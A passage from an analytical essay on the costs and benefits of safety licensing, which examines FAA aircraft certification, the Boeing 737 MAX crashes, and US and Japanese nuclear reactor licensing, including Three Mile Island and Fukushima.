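| Airworthiness certificate | Individual aircraft | This aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly |
| Air operator certificate | Airline | The airline can maintain its aircraft and train its crews |
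| Licence and type rating | Pilot | The pilot has the skill and experience to fly this model |

Each approval covers a different kind of failure. The 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 came from a design flaw that every aircraft of that model shared. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. No design review could have caught that production failure.

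The authority can also order changes to aircraft already in service. *Review of Regulatory Emphasis on Transportation Safety in the United States, 2002–2009* (Waycaster, Matsumura and colleagues, 2018) counted 3,297 FAA rules from the 2000s, of which 2,140 were these orders, known as airworthiness directives.

The manufacturer's country certifies an aircraft's design, and other countries usually accept its findings after a limited check of their own. The airline's country licenses the airline.

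### A long fall in the risk of flying

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk of dying per passenger boarding around the world. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their results:

| Period | One death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

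Passengers' risk of death per boarding has roughly halved every decade and is now about 1/39 of its initial level. It still varies greatly between countries. In 2018–2022 it was about one death per 80 million boardings in the safest group, which includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, and about the same in a second group that includes Brazil, India and Turkey. In the rest of the world it was about one per 2.2 million, 36.5 times as high as in the safest group.

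The second group had been much more dangerous in 2008–2017, at one death per 7.4 million boardings, according to MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*. Licensing is unlikely to have improved tenfold in so short a time, so luck probably helped. The two safer groups had 153 deaths in 2018–2022, and a single crash in China caused 123 of them. Without that crash, their combined rate would have been about one death per 400 million boardings.

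These comparisons also say little about design approval, because deaths caused by the 737 MAX's American-certified design count against Indonesia and Ethiopia.

Sources differ on whether fatal accidents rose or fell in 2025. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, recorded a fall from ten to four on scheduled flights, although deaths rose from 296 to 387. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), which defines accidents differently, recorded a rise from seven to eight, with 394 deaths on board. Two crashes caused 77% of those deaths. One was the collision of an American regional jet with an Army helicopter near Washington, the first major crash of a US airliner since 2009. The five-year fatal accident rate has still fallen, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

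### What licensing adds to better technology

Much of the improvement came from outside the licensing system. *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) credits more reliable engines, better weather forecasts, flight simulators and a better understanding of human error. Devices that warn pilots when they are flying towards the ground have almost eliminated such crashes among aircraft that carry them.

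But the FAA began requiring those warning devices on large airliners in the 1970s, so engineers and regulators can both claim credit for the lives saved. Suppose a device would save 20 lives a year once the whole fleet had it, and airlines would have fitted it voluntarily five years after the rule's deadline. The rule then saved at most 100 lives, and the engineers deserve the credit for lives saved after those five years. Nobody has done this calculation for the whole history of aviation safety. It would require guessing when airlines would have bought each device voluntarily.

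Accident investigation is also separate from licensing in principle. The US National Transportation Safety Board finds the causes of crashes but cannot order anyone to fix them, so it often depends on the FAA to turn its recommendations into rules. Many countries investigate poorly. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents between 2019 and 2023, and only 19% in Africa. Africa also had the highest accident rate in 2025, at 7.86 per million flights, six times the world average. Some of the difference in accident rates that people attribute to weak licensing may therefore come from failing to learn from earlier crashes.

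### Do countries with better regulators have fewer crashes?

ICAO audits how well governments oversee aviation. Its audits from 2022 to 2024 used 790 questions on matters such as aviation law, the licensing of airlines and pilots, inspections and accident investigation. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* puts the average at 68.7% in 2024, up from 62.5% ten years earlier. Countries scored 74% on granting licences and certificates, but 63% on surveillance afterwards and 57% on resolving the safety problems they found.

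Regions with weaker oversight have more accidents. AeroSafety World (2007), the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation, called the relationship in ICAO's early data "extraordinarily strong". But that analysis compared regions, and there are so few that almost any difference between rich and poor parts of the world would correlate with their accident rates. *Monitoring Safety* (Werfelman, 2012) reports that ICAO later repeated that audit scores correlate with accident rates.

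Comparing individual countries is more informative. In *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, Spence (2013) found that countries complying more closely with ICAO's standards had lower fatality rates, whatever their wealth or the size of their airline industry. In a later version, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) again found that compliance was associated with fatality rates, but found that national income and population were too.

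Higher income doesn't seem to make flying safer automatically. Between 2000 and 2007, developing countries that were catching up economically did not have safer airlines than poorer ones, according to *Airline passengers in developing countries face 13 times crash risk as US* (2010). Barnett, whose study the article describes, speculated that these countries' cultures, including how far people defer to authority, had changed more slowly than their economies. But Enomoto and Geisler (2017) point out in *Culture and Plane Crashes* that early studies linking deference to crashes had not controlled for income. Barnett (2013) found in *Moving Up* that the advancing countries then improved in 2008–2012 while the poorest fell behind. The delay may reflect the years a country needs to turn new wealth into trained inspectors, but airlines gradually replacing old aircraft could also explain it.

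The quality of government is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Predictors of Societal Accident Proneness Across 92 Countries* (2016) found that airline safety was strongly correlated with deaths on the roads and at work, and that corruption and education predicted all three together. An aviation authority does not affect road deaths, so something broader must explain part of the pattern. Effective governments also get better audit scores, according to *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026).

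The raw correlation therefore probably exaggerates what oversight achieves. Controlling for government quality would understate it, because a competent government makes flying safer partly by running a competent aviation authority. ICAO's own estimate has a similar weakness to the raw correlation. It compares actual fatal accidents since 1999, when the audits began, with the number there would have been at the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years. That assumes the rate would otherwise have stopped falling, although the risk to passengers had been falling for decades before the audits. ICAO acknowledges that technology and other measures also contributed.

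Airlines on the register of IATA's private safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Both groups hold government licences, so the audit may have improved safety beyond what licensing achieves. But, as with the industry inspections of ships, careful firms may be the ones that volunteer.

### Small aircraft and the price of approval

The FAA lets some small private aircraft fly without a type certificate, which allows a comparison between certified and uncertified aircraft that is not possible with airliners. Amateurs can build "experimental" aircraft at home, and makers of light-sport aircraft can declare that their own products meet an industry standard.

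Carolina Anderson, an aviation researcher, studied more than 3,000 accidents between 2004 and 2011. According to AVweb's *Research Study: Aircraft Certification Rules Don't Necessarily Improve Safety*, Anderson concluded that excessive regulation makes flying more dangerous, but the statistics support a weaker claim. The type of certification made no significant difference to structural failures or crashes into terrain. Older certified designs had more accidents in which the pilot lost control, but the rate per hour flown did not differ significantly. Amateur-built aircraft had a distinct problem with engine failures, often soon after they were built, which suggests that a more thorough check might have helped.

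The better argument is that certification raises the price of safety equipment, so fewer owners buy it. Anderson would have had to pay about $27,000 to fit an autopilot to a certified 1980 Cessna, while one for an experimental aircraft cost $1,800. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an instrument that warns of a stall cost $500 to $600 in an experimental aircraft and $5,000 to $6,000 in a certified one. Suppose a certified device prevents half of the accidents it is meant for and an uncertified one prevents 40%. If 10% of owners would buy the first and 40% would buy the second, requiring certification means these accidents fall by 5% instead of 16%. The FAA accepted part of this argument in 2017, when it replaced many detailed requirements for small aircraft with broader performance standards. The Flight Safety Foundation (2017) reported that the FAA expected the change to bring in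 safety equipment faster and at lower cost.

Lawsuits can have the same effect. Oster and colleagues describe a study that found that strict product liability had raised the price of new small aircraft, so owners kept flying old ones and had more accidents. Replacing certification with liability would not necessarily get safer aircraft into the air sooner.

Anderson's later work points in favour of certification. *A Comparison of Special Category Light-Sport and Corresponding Type-Certificated Aircraft Safety* (Anderson, Stolzer and Boyd, 2018) found 20.2 accidents per 100,000 flying hours among light-sport aircraft in 2009–2010, compared with 1.3 among similar certified aircraft. But the pilots in the light-sport accidents had about half as much experience in the model they were flying, and more of them were students.

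The fifteenfold gap is also probably much too large. The researchers counted accidents only for certified aircraft weighing up to 1,321 pounds, but used flying hours for all single-engine piston aircraft with one to three seats. A two-seat Cessna 152, which can weigh 1,670 pounds at takeoff, would add to the hours but not to the accidents. Anderson's earlier study found a threefold gap, although its uncertified group included amateur-built aircraft. Neither comparison isolates the effect of certifying the design.

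### The 1,500-hour rule and the cost of the last few deaths

A strict licensing rule may not address the accident that prompted it. In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress responded by requiring airline co-pilots to have about 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from 250. The rule took effect in 2013, with lower minimums for military pilots and some aviation graduates. Both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours, and the FAA's own evaluation found no measurable relationship between the requirement and accidents.

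The US had no major airline crash between 2009 and 2025, a record that supporters cite in defense of its flight-hour requirement for co-pilots. But Congress also required better training, and the FAA tightened the rules on pilots' rest, so the safety record cannot show which change mattered. European airlines also have a very good record, although their co-pilots can start with far fewer hours.

The rule could increase total deaths if a shortage of pilots makes airlines cancel flights and some passengers drive instead. Waycaster and colleagues put the American death rate in 2002–2009 at 0.038 per billion passenger miles on airlines and 9.09 in private cars. Airline accidents killed an average of 21 people a year. Even if a rule had prevented all of those deaths, it would have saved no lives overall if it had shifted 2.3 billion passenger miles a year, about 0.4% of airline travel, onto the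 roads. The true break-even figure is somewhat higher, because trips that replace flights are mostly on motorways, which are safer than the average road.

New airline rules are expensive relative to the few deaths that remain. Waycaster and colleagues found that they cost $31 million for each airline death that occurred, compared with $0.15 million for each death in a private car. At the time, the government valued preventing a death at $9.1 million. Even if the airline rules had prevented every death, they would not have been worth their cost, unless deaths would otherwise have risen. Deaths might well have risen, and the total over eight years depends heavily on whether one large airliner crashes. The figures are a reason to doubt that further airline rules are the best use of safety money. They don't measure the value of the rules already in force, and those rules may be why so few people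 were dying.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX as an update of a design the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilots' involvement. A false reading from a single sensor could activate it.

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, partly because the agency has too few specialists to check everything itself. By November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the 737 MAX met the rules. Boeing therefore did much of the checking on its own aircraft, and FAA officials relied on the company to tell them which parts needed their attention.

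Boeing did not tell the FAA enough about MCAS. During development, Boeing made the system about four times as powerful and extended it to lower speeds. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the certification documents did not reflect these changes or describe MCAS as a whole. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. A congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and that Boeing had not told the FAA. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, without knowing how powerful it had become.

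In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a plane flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air until it crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way in March 2019, killing 157 people. Other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did, and the American grounding lasted 20 months.

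| Item | Amount | Is it a loss to society? |
|---|---|---|
| 346 deaths, at $10 million each | $3.5 billion | Yes |
| Boeing's compensation to airlines (2020 estimate) | $8.3 billion | A transfer, though it pays for some real losses |
| Higher cost of building the aircraft (2020 estimate) | $6.3 billion | Mostly |
| Cost of halting and restarting production (2020 estimate) | $4.0 billion | Mostly |
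| Penalties in 2021, 2022 and 2025 | $0.7 billion | No, a transfer to the government |
| Funds for victims' families in 2021 and 2025 | $0.9 billion | No, the deaths are already counted |
| Safety and compliance work agreed in 2025 | $0.5 billion | Yes |

Boeing's share of this is about $20.7 billion, not counting lost orders or most of the families' lawsuits. Adding the often-quoted $2.5 billion settlement of 2021 would double-count $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines that Boeing had already recorded. Adding the airlines' own losses, such as the $828 million that Southwest reported for 2019, would also double-count any portion that Boeing reimbursed.

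Most of Boeing's costs came from the grounding, so they were partly a cost of licensing. But if the FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes was right, crashes as deadly as the first two would have killed about 2,600 people, a loss of $26 billion before discounting. Much of the benefit of preventing those crashes came from fixing the software, and a quicker repair could have achieved it more cheaply. However, grounding the MAX after the first crash would have saved the 157 people who died in the second.

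Congress tightened the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do delegated work, and managers who pressure them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems and their assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also set a deadline for modern cockpit alerts. The last MAX models would have missed that deadline, and Congress waived it in 2022 on the condition that the whole MAX fleet get further protection against false sensor readings.

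The FAA certified the largest model, the MAX 10, in October 2026 after years of delay, which triggered those requirements (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Vasile expected deliveries to begin in 2027 (2026, *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*). By early December, Canada expected to complete its own approval within weeks (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*).

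The FAA has also started to delegate again. In July 2026, after an eight-month review, it restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). This is less risky than letting a manufacturer judge a new system that the FAA does not understand, because an inspector can compare each aircraft with an approved design. The agency still checks production directly. In November, Boeing had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

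The Boeing 737 MAX is mainly evidence against weakened licensing. The FAA approved a system it did not understand, relying on assurances from Boeing, which gained from the approval. A reviewer with the full facts would have had good reason to demand a second sensor. Without licensing, the FAA would have had no power to require one or to ground the aircraft.

Any estimate of the losses that aircraft certification prevents has to subtract some of the 346 deaths in the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA delegated certification work to Boeing because Boeing will always know more about its aircraft than the FAA does, so failures caused by delegation should count against licensing. The licensing rules also gave Boeing a reason to update a 1960s design instead of certifying a new one, and to play down MCAS so that the FAA would not require simulator training.

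## Nuclear power

Researchers can compare American reactors in a way they cannot compare airliners, because each older reactor went through its own licensing review, and some reviews took several times as long as others. Operators must report what goes wrong afterwards, so researchers can check whether reactors with longer reviews ran more safely. But these studies measure minor incidents, which may account for little of the long-run loss. Fukushima alone has cost more than all other recorded nuclear accidents combined.

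### How the United States licenses a reactor

All the older American reactors needed a construction permit and an operating licence. To get the permit, a utility submitted a preliminary safety report, which could leave much of the design unfinished. During construction, the utility applied for the licence with a final report that described the plant, analysed its safety and proposed operating limits. The regulator's staff checked both reports and asked for amendments, and states and local opponents could object at hearings. A newer procedure combines the permit and the operating licence in one licence.

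Benson found no case in which the regulator rejected an application. Utilities withdrew every application that failed. They dropped early plans for reactors at Bodega Bay, California, and in New York City after the regulator's staff signalled that approval was unlikely, so the lack of rejections does not mean that the regulator would have approved every application.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over safety regulation in 1975, keeps inspectors at every plant. GAO, Congress's audit agency, notes that NRC staff rely on professional judgement to decide how serious a problem is. The NRC can fine an operator or shut a plant, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants closed for years. But the Los Angeles Times' *Clear Rules for Closing Nuclear Plants Urged* reports GAO's complaint that the NRC was slow to use that power, letting violations continue for so long that accidents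 sometimes forced utilities to close plants themselves.

### Why reviews became longer

Reviews lengthened sharply around 1970. Benson compares average review times before and after the 1971 court ruling on environmental assessments:

| Timing of the application | Construction permit | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Approved before the ruling | 14 months | 21 months |
| Under review at the time | 40 months | 46 months |
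| Filed after the ruling | 33 months | 82 months |

The new paperwork cannot explain the whole increase, because operating-licence reviews kept getting longer through the 1970s, after utilities had time to adapt. Safety requirements were also multiplying. In 1973 alone the staff issued 36 new guides to the rules on designing and building plants. State governments also began to oppose reactors, and operating licences took about 9% longer where a state was one standard deviation more active than average.

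Benson cites a 1979 study by the economist Linda Cohen, who found that officials rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections opponents raised at construction-permit hearings. Hearings with objections about accidents still took 11 months longer than others. Cohen concluded that most of the delay came from the staff's own doubts about reactor safety, and warned that proposals to streamline licensing might therefore make reactors less safe.

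### Did longer reviews make reactors safer?

Benson tested this with the incident reports that operators filed between 1984 and 2020. The reports cover events such as unplanned shutdowns, failed safety equipment and breaches of the plant's operating limits. The data start in 1984 because the NRC then gave all reactors the same reporting criteria. They cover 115 reactors and 45,235 reactor-months, more than half of which had no report at all. Benson used a Poisson model, which suits counts that are often zero. Its main result amounts to this:

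Expected reports per month = C × (operating-licence review time)^(−0.4)

C stands for everything else in the model, including the year, the reactor's age and size, its builders' experience, its type of owner and the politics of its state. A review that lasted 1% longer was associated with 0.4% fewer reports, and one twice as long with 24% fewer. The rise in the average review from 21 to 82 months corresponds to a fall of 42%. When Benson changed the other factors in the model, the 0.4 figure ranged from 0.27 to 0.51, still a sizeable effect.

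Neither the time spent reviewing the construction permit nor a state's opposition made a detectable difference. Benson suggests that the permit reviews dealt mostly with basic design questions that general rules settled for all reactors, while the operating-licence reviews set limits for the particular plant. This explanation is plausible, but Benson could not test it without the contents of the licences.

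Benson says the study's design does not establish causation. One weakness is that the review time for an operating licence included time when the utility was still building the plant. Two Tennessee reactors had extremely long "reviews" because their owner suspended construction. A slow, careful builder could therefore have both a long review and a reliable plant, even if the review improved nothing. When Benson controlled for construction time and cost, the estimate stayed at 0.4. This makes the alternative explanation less likely, but Benson had no measure of construction quality.

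Benson also found that newer reactors showed no safety advantage over older ones, even though they had generally had longer reviews. If longer reviews cut incidents by two-fifths, the newer reactors should have had noticeably fewer incidents. The older reactors may have caught up when the regulator made them meet new general rules, or the newer designs may have had problems that offset the better review. Nichols and Wildavsky argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each added safety device interacts with the rest of the plant and can create a new hazard. Review time may also have little effect, and the 0.4 may reflect some difference between reactors that Benson could not measure.

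The largest improvement came long after the reactors got their licences. The typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, and the steepest fall came before the NRC changed the reporting criteria in 2001. Licensing reviews may have helped at the start, but most of the improvement since 1984 must have come from how operators ran and repaired their plants and from the oversight they were under.

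### Violations that inspectors miss

GAO reported in 1987 that NRC inspectors had found 12,170 safety violations in six years. That count depends on how hard inspectors looked as well as on how many violations there were. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein 1989) used more than 1,000 inspections to model these two factors separately.

One way to estimate how many violations go undetected is to compare inspectors. Suppose two inspectors visit equally safe plants, and one finds violations on 30% of visits while the other finds them on 15%. The second must be missing violations on at least half of the visits where there are any, and the first may be missing some too. Feinstein's models also allowed for violations that last from one inspection to the next, and he used them to study whether undetected violations are connected with abnormal occurrences at the plant.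 Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, object that the method relies on strong assumptions about the statistical distribution of unobserved variables, and that economic theory gives no reason to prefer those assumptions.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections* describes rusty streams visible on top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in the spring of 2000. The owner assumed water was leaking from above and restarted the reactor. Two years later, workers found that leaking coolant had eaten a football-sized hole into the vessel's head. The NRC fined the owner more than $5 million. An incident count for 2000 and 2001 would have given little sign of the danger.

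More monitoring can improve reporting without making a plant safer. French law requires local commissions to monitor nuclear plants, and their annual budgets range from about €5,000 to more than €190,000. Bizet and colleagues studied the effects of larger budgets. Local governments might spend more where they are worried about a plant, so the researchers used budget changes caused by errors in the governments' revenue forecasts, which are unrelated to safety. They also looked separately at automatic shutdowns, which operators cannot hide because the plant's electricity output changes.

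An extra €2,000 a year led plants to report about 1% more incidents, but the researchers found no significant improvement in safety. This kind of detection bias could also distort Benson's results in either direction.

### After Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the accident cost billions of dollars in damage, clean-up and lawsuits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by requiring better control rooms and more training, and by inspecting plants more closely. The utilities set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980 every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined. INPO evaluates plants, accredits training programmes, spreads lessons from incidents and helps members with recurring faults. By 1985 it had more than 400 employees and a budget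 of $44 million.

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) examined whether nuclear plants became more reliable. It used 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991 to estimate the risk that each period would end in an unplanned outage. These outages are a useful precursor to accidents because most begin with an emergency shutdown, which strains the equipment. The risk is high just after a restart, then falls and later rises again, so the study let it vary with time since restart and estimated how far each plant was above or below the usual pattern.

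The average risk was 20% lower in 1980–1985 and 49% lower in 1986–1991 than in 1976–1979. Two patterns suggest that the reforms contributed. Plants normally improve quickly at first and then more slowly, but these improved faster in their second decade, when the slower reforms were taking effect. The worst plants also improved the most, and the NRC and INPO had most reason to concentrate on them. Twelve of the 15 plants with the highest initial risk improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest.

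Plants that had merely been unlucky in the 1970s would also have improved without any reform. David and colleagues reject luck as an explanation because the safest plants stayed about as safe as before. But the estimated risk rose at only three plants, all among the six that had started with the lowest risk. These rises were not statistically significant, but luck would produce this pattern. Luck could therefore explain some of the convergence between plants, though it cannot explain why the average risk halved.

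The study's measure, outage risk, can miss serious safety flaws. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the site's other reactor had the lowest outage risk. It had the same valve flaw that played a major role in the accident, but the flaw had not caused frequent outages.

Nobody can separate the NRC's contribution from INPO's, because every plant was subject to both. INPO has some advantages as an inspector, because its members know the technology and an accident at one plant can turn the public and the regulator against all of them. But its findings were confidential, so outsiders could not easily check its work. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reports that a campaign group obtained what appeared to be INPO's findings and accused the NRC of missing problems that INPO had found. The NRC replied that INPO's inspections went beyond safety. INPO would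 probably have been less effective without a regulator that could close plants that ignored INPO's advice.

One later NRC requirement is easier to study by itself. In 1988 the agency told all operators to do a probabilistic safety analysis of their plants. *Managing Safety‐Related Disruptions* used records from 101 reactors between 1985 and 1998 and found that safety-related disruptions fell by 8–27% per month after operators submitted the analysis. Plants were already improving, which the study tried to account for with time trends. The range is wide, but the result supports the idea that an authority can reduce harm by making firms investigate risks they might otherwise ignore.

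### When plants faced market prices

Around 2000, several states stopped regulating the price of electricity from power plants, and utilities sold about half of all American reactors to independent producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at the rest, and found that safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned shutdowns and fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure among workers. They also generated more electricity.

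Hausman thinks the new owners took more care because they lost the profits from electricity sales during a shutdown. A utility with regulated prices could recover more of its costs from customers, so it lost less from a shutdown.

When Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in this research, the estimated effect of reactor sales on unplanned shutdowns became much smaller. It was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008, so it is weak evidence that the sales made reactors safer. Benson found about 17% fewer incident reports at reactors that had been sold, but warns against reading this as cause and effect. The studies agree more on the limited conclusion that the sales did not lead to a visible decline in safety.

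The states ended price regulation, but the NRC's safety licensing stayed in force throughout, so neither result shows that reactors can do without a licence. Hausman's explanation depends on that licensing, since owners fear a long shutdown partly because the NRC can order one. She adds that the profit motive could fail to protect safety at a plant about to close, and that nobody could measure the effect on the risk of a catastrophe.

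### The cap on liability

Owners also have less reason to prevent a catastrophe because they would not have to pay for all of it. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress first passed in 1957, guarantees some compensation to victims and limits what the industry owes. As Dubin and Rothwell (1987) describe in *Preparing for the Improbable*, each reactor then had $160 million of private insurance. If an accident did more harm than that, reactor owners would together pay up to another $500 million, or $5 million for each of the roughly 100 reactors. Above $660 million, neither the owner nor its suppliers had to pay victims anything. In exchange, owners accepted strict liability for serious accidents. Congress has since raised the limit to about $16 billion, mostly by increasing what each owner must contribute after an accident.

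Dubin and Rothwell found that a larger contribution gave owners little more reason to be careful if everyone paid the same. Under their assumptions, there are 100 reactors, each with a 0.03% chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance that one of them has an accident is about 3%, so an owner who would have to contribute $105 million after an accident at any of them expects to pay about $3.15 million a year. New equipment that cuts the risk at the owner's reactor by a tenth reduces that expected payment by only about $3,000, because the other 99 reactors are as dangerous as before. But if installing the equipment earns a 30% discount on the contribution, the owner saves about $945,000 a year.

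Dubin and Rothwell applied this to equipment that the NRC had required after Three Mile Island without setting a common deadline. They calculated how many years an average owner would wait before installing it:

| Contribution per reactor after an accident | Wait if everyone pays the same | Wait if safer reactors get a 30% discount |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.8 years | 3.6 years |
| $65 million | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
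| $105 million | 3.4 years | 0.5 years |

Different assumptions about costs and accident rates would change the exact figures but not the reason for the difference. A licensing authority could get the same result by setting an early deadline. Unlike a deadline, the discount would also reward owners who went beyond the requirement, provided someone could judge which reactors were safer.

Even with liability capped, a nuclear plant's owner has a strong financial interest in preventing accidents that would wreck the plant. The Three Mile Island accident cost the owner more than it cost the public, and cleaning up the damaged reactor alone was expected to cost $1 billion. Owners have much less financial interest in precautions that would only reduce harm outside the site, such as a stronger containment building, but a licence can require them.

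### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The water flooded most of the backup generators, the cooling failed and three reactor cores melted. Wheatley and colleagues put the cost at $166 billion. By 2023 the Japanese government's estimate for compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant was ¥23.4 trillion, or about $160 billion at the time. Neither figure includes the deaths caused by burning more coal and gas after Japan shut its other reactors. The $660 million available under the American system in 1987 would have covered 0.4% of the $166 billion, and $16 billion would cover about a tenth.

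Japanese law had no such cap. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was liable for all the harm but could not pay, so the government had to finance the compensation and take control of the company. Abolishing the American cap would therefore not be enough to make owners bear the full cost of a disaster.

Japan also had a licensing regime, but it failed to prevent the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament (2012) called the accident "profoundly manmade". It found that the regulator and TEPCO, the plant's operator, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all its power. The regulator did not make TEPCO act. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but the plant's defences were designed for 5.7. It gave the regulator the higher figure only four days before the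 accident.

The investigation concluded that the industry had captured its regulator, which belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. TEPCO knew more than its regulators, who tended to accept its reasons for delay. The United States had split up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s because of the same conflict between promotion and safety. Japan created a more independent regulator in 2012.

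The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres, but it shut down safely, largely because its owner had decided decades earlier to build on higher ground. The same government had licensed both plants, so the difference came from the owners, which makes the licence look even weaker as a safeguard. If licences had required Onagawa's margin of safety at every plant, they might have prevented most of the $166 billion loss.

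An estimate of how much nuclear licensing reduces losses should include Fukushima, because the plant was licensed. An estimate that excluded the accident because the regulator was bad would measure the value of an ideal regime. But the accident does not show that reactors would be as safe without a regulator, since TEPCO would have had even less reason to improve its tsunami defences.

### How often do disasters happen?

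The value of preventing another Fukushima depends on how likely one is, and estimates differ enormously. Dubin and Rothwell give several from the 1970s and 1980s, which can be compared with the world's record since then:

| Basis of the estimate | Event | Yearly chance per reactor | Frequency with 400 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government study, 1975 | Core melt | 0.005% | One every 50 years |
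| NRC, mid-1980s | Core melt | 0.03% | One every 8 years |
| Three accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years | Core melt | 0.015% | One every 17 years |
| Insurance premiums, 1987 | Serious harm outside the plant | 0.9% | Three or four a year |
| Wheatley and colleagues' later analysis | Loss as large as Fukushima's | 0.001–0.003% | One every 90–220 years |

The insurers' figure is the easiest to reject. Dubin and Rothwell derived it from an average premium of $800,000 a year, assuming that 60% covered administration and that a serious accident would cost the insurers $35 million. They thought either the insurance was very expensive to run or insurers expected many more accidents than the NRC did. Serious accidents have been far rarer than the three or four a year this figure implies, so the premiums were probably high. In 1983 the insurers refunded 37% of the premiums from ten years earlier.

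The 1975 estimate looks too optimistic. At that rate, 20,000 reactor-years should have produced one core melt on average, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%. The comparison is imperfect because the study covered American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened in the Soviet Union and Japan. The count of three is also debatable because it includes Fukushima's three melted cores as one accident and excludes smaller partial melts, such as the one at Saint-Laurent in France in 1980.

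Not every core melt becomes a disaster, so the last row of the table can be much lower than the others without contradicting them. The value of reducing the risk depends heavily on which row is used. If a Fukushima-sized loss has a 0.001–0.003% yearly chance at each reactor, halving that chance is worth roughly $1 million to $2.5 million per reactor each year. If every core melt cost as much as Fukushima and the historical rate continued, halving that rate would be worth about $12 million per reactor each year. These estimates exclude the possibility of an accident worse than Fukushima.

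### The American reforms of 2024–2026

The United States is now trying to license reactors faster. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024, and the president signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. The order gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order also directs the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

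The NRC finalised the first major change to its reactor rules under the order in October 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that a company can support its application with data from demonstration reactors run under the Energy and War Departments. The company must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety. This avoids repeating good tests, but the NRC must notice when a test does not apply to the commercial design.

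Another rule will speed up hearings on contested applications by starting them soon after the NRC accepts an objection for hearing, rather than after the staff finish the technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most cases should take about a year, when many used to take several years. The rule doesn't change the safety standards. Since officials rejected most objections in Cohen's study, shorter hearings may do little harm to safety, as long as the staff still have time to resolve their own doubts.

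The change to the NRC's independent safety committee carries more risk. The committee will concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This is a sensible use of experts if the NRC can tell in advance which issues are significant. But independent review is most useful for catching problems the regulator has overlooked, and the regulator is unlikely to refer those to the committee.

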